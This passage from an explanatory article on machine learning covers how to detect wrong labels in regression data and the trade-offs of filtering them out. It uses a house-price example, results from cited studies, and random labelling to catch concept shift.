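$$s(x,y) = \frac{|y-f(x)|}{u(x)+\sigma(x)}.$$

The first, $u(x)$, is committee disagreement, expressed as a standard deviation. It tends to be large where there are few similar samples. The second, $\sigma(x)$, is the expected size of the error, which a separate model learns to predict. It is large where similar inputs have widely varying labels.

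Suppose the predictions for a flat and a houseboat both differ from their labels by 100,000 euros. If the flat has a $u$ of 5,000 and a $\sigma$ of 15,000, it scores 5. If the houseboat has a $u$ of 60,000 and a $\sigma$ of 40,000, it scores 1, so the flat's label is more suspicious. In an artificial data set with 27 wrong labels, this score found 19, while the plain gap found 6.

When many labels are wrong, they also distort the model and its uncertainties. Zhou and colleagues therefore try removing different shares of the data, starting with the worst-scoring labels, and retrain the model each time. They choose the share that gives the best predictions for the whole data set, including the removed samples. The table shows the results for five data sets with known true values. The last column follows from the other three.

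| Data | Wrong labels before | Samples removed | Wrong labels after | Share of removed labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide in air | 5.1% | 7.0% | 4.9% | 8% |
| Novelty of metaphors | 6.6% | 18.0% | 6.0% | 9% |
| Politeness, Stack Exchange | 11.9% | 5.0% | 8.2% | 82% |
| Politeness, Wikipedia | 23.0% | 24.0% | 12.6% | 56% |
| Telomere length (simulated) | 4.7% | 18.0% | 0.1% | 26% |

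The filter found nearly every wrong label in the telomere data, but about three quarters of the samples it removed were correctly labelled. On the air data, it did little better than removing samples at random. The air labels came from a cheap sensor whose readings drift over time. If many labels are wrong in the same direction, the model learns the bias, and its predictions stay close to the wrong labels. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical procedure can detect systematic errors of this kind.

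These results favour using the score to decide which labels to check, rather than which samples to delete. However, *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that relabelling often leaves errors in place or adds new ones. One precaution is to hide the model's prediction from whoever relabels the sample. Seeing the prediction can bias the new label towards it, as may have happened when the C3R2 astronomers rechecked their redshifts.

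Dividing by $u(x)$ also makes wrong labels harder to find in active learning. Samples chosen for a high OOD score usually lie where $u$ is large, so a wrong label there gets a low error score. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) explains that where data is sparse, the data alone often can't distinguish a wrong label from a valid exception. Measuring the sample a second time can show which it is.

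### Four new sales

The estate agent can combine both kinds of score. Suppose four more houses have sold. The agent first measures how far each one is from the original five training houses, using the same threshold of 20 square metres. The agent then compares each recorded price with the original line's prediction and treats a gap of more than 20 percent as large.

| House (m²) | Distance (m²) | Predicted price | Recorded price | Decision |
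|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 270,000 | 275,000 | Keep |
| 70 | 10 | 210,000 | 420,000 | Check the label |
| 160 | 40 | 480,000 | 490,000 | Keep, as it helps fill a gap |
| 220 | 100 | 660,000 | 420,000 | Check the label, then look for similar houses |

If the contract price for the 70-square-metre house is 240,000 euros, someone swapped two digits and the agent corrects the label. If 420,000 is right, the agent looks at other recent sales of ordinary houses. If those prices are around twice the predictions, the market has changed and the old labels need replacing. If they are scattered widely above and below the predictions, single sales are noisy and the agent needs more of them to estimate the average.

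If the price of the 220-square-metre house is confirmed, large houses may cost less per square metre, or this one may have a damp cellar. A few more sales of large houses would help show which explanation is right.

The predictions must come from a model that hasn't trained on the sample being checked. If the agent adds the 220-square-metre house to the original five and refits the line, the line shifts towards it and the gap shrinks from 240,000 euros to about 39,000, which would pass the check. For the 70-square-metre house, the gap would shrink only from 210,000 euros to about 171,000. Unusual inputs pull the line more strongly, so their wrong labels are easier to miss. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by using cross-validation to predict every label.

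### Filtering out the rare cases

In the prostate data, filtering also made predictions worse for rare cases. In an appendix, Seedat and colleagues separately examined the 3 percent of patients with the highest PSA levels. Filtering roughly halved the average error over all patients, from 0.085 to about 0.04, but raised the error for this rare group from 0.315 to around 0.6. Training only on the samples that the filter had removed gave an error of 0.22 to 0.29 for the group, lower than training on all the data.

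The main text's claim that TRIAGE keeps "strong performance" on such outcomes is inconsistent with these numbers. TRIAGE did help the younger patients, who are also a minority in the data. The appendix suggests training a separate model for the rare patients on the removed samples. But it defines these patients by their PSA level, which the model is supposed to predict, so a doctor wouldn't know which model to use for a new patient.

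A filter can also make a rare group look rarer than it is. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, studied images of construction workers in which a program had estimated the positions of body joints. A quality filter rejected people whose estimated joint positions were too uncertain. By four measures, workers who were kneeling or bending passed the filter at only 0.26 to 0.66 times the rate of the others. They made up about 2 percent of the examples that remained. Nobody had checked the rejected workers' poses by hand, so the exact rates are uncertain, but kneeling or bending workers passed less often by all four measures.

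Agarwal and colleagues recommend checking samples of both the data a filter keeps and the data it removes. They also suggest keeping a worker's outline to train a person detector even when the joint positions are unusable. In a regression data set, the equivalent is to remove a doubtful label but keep the input in the pool, so that the region still shows up as a gap.

Another option is to keep doubtful labels but limit their influence. The Huber loss, for example, penalises a gap $r$ by

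$$\ell(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le \delta,\\ \delta|r| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 & \text{if } |r| > \delta. \end{cases}$$

Once the gap between the label and the prediction exceeds $\delta$, the gradient with respect to the prediction stops growing. *Dual-Granularity Learning for Regression with Continuous Noisy Labels* (Guo, Wang and Yi, 2026) builds on losses of this kind. Its method corrects small label errors individually. For larger errors, it relies less on the label's exact value and more on the rough order of the samples. The method keeps rare cases, but it still weakens the influence of a correct label that is far from the prediction.

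### Random labels against concept shift

All the checks so far need labels that reflect current conditions. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested four label-free monitors on 1.37 million loans. Under concept shift alone, all four readings stayed exactly the same, like the estate agent's scores when prices doubled.

Developers therefore need to label a small random sample at regular intervals. Ecologists can remeasure soil carbon at old field plots. An estate agent can't repeat a sale, but can record a few random new ones each month. The sample must be random because choosing inputs by OOD score misses ordinary ones, and searching based on past errors misses regions where the model used to be right.

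How large the sample must be depends on how widespread the change is. If it affects a share $p$ of the inputs, the chance that $n$ random labels include at least one affected input is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

To have a 95 percent chance of labelling at least one affected input, you need 5 randomly chosen inputs if the change affects half of all inputs, 29 if it affects a tenth, and 299 if it affects one in a hundred. The real numbers are higher when labels are noisy, because a single affected input may not be enough to show the change.

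To detect changes that affect only some inputs, *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) divides the labelling budget between inputs near those with large past errors and regions that have gone longest without a label. It raises an alarm when a running average of the largest errors, or of their spread, becomes too high.

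They tested the method on four artificial functions, with 20 labels per round and a change affecting 1 percent of the input space. On average, the method detected sudden changes with a 39 percent shorter delay than random sampling. Small changes were still hard to find. On the function with two inputs, a change three times as large as the noise took about 18 rounds to detect, even with the better budget split. A change as large as the noise took about 120 rounds, not much less than the 200 rounds between false alarms.

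A simpler approach is to label randomly chosen samples and increase the labelling rate when there are signs of a change. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes a 2018 classification study in which this improved accuracy on most of the data sets.

Fresh labels can also arrive late. Solozobov gives delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. A lender who samples today's loans may therefore not notice until next year that borrowers have started to behave differently.
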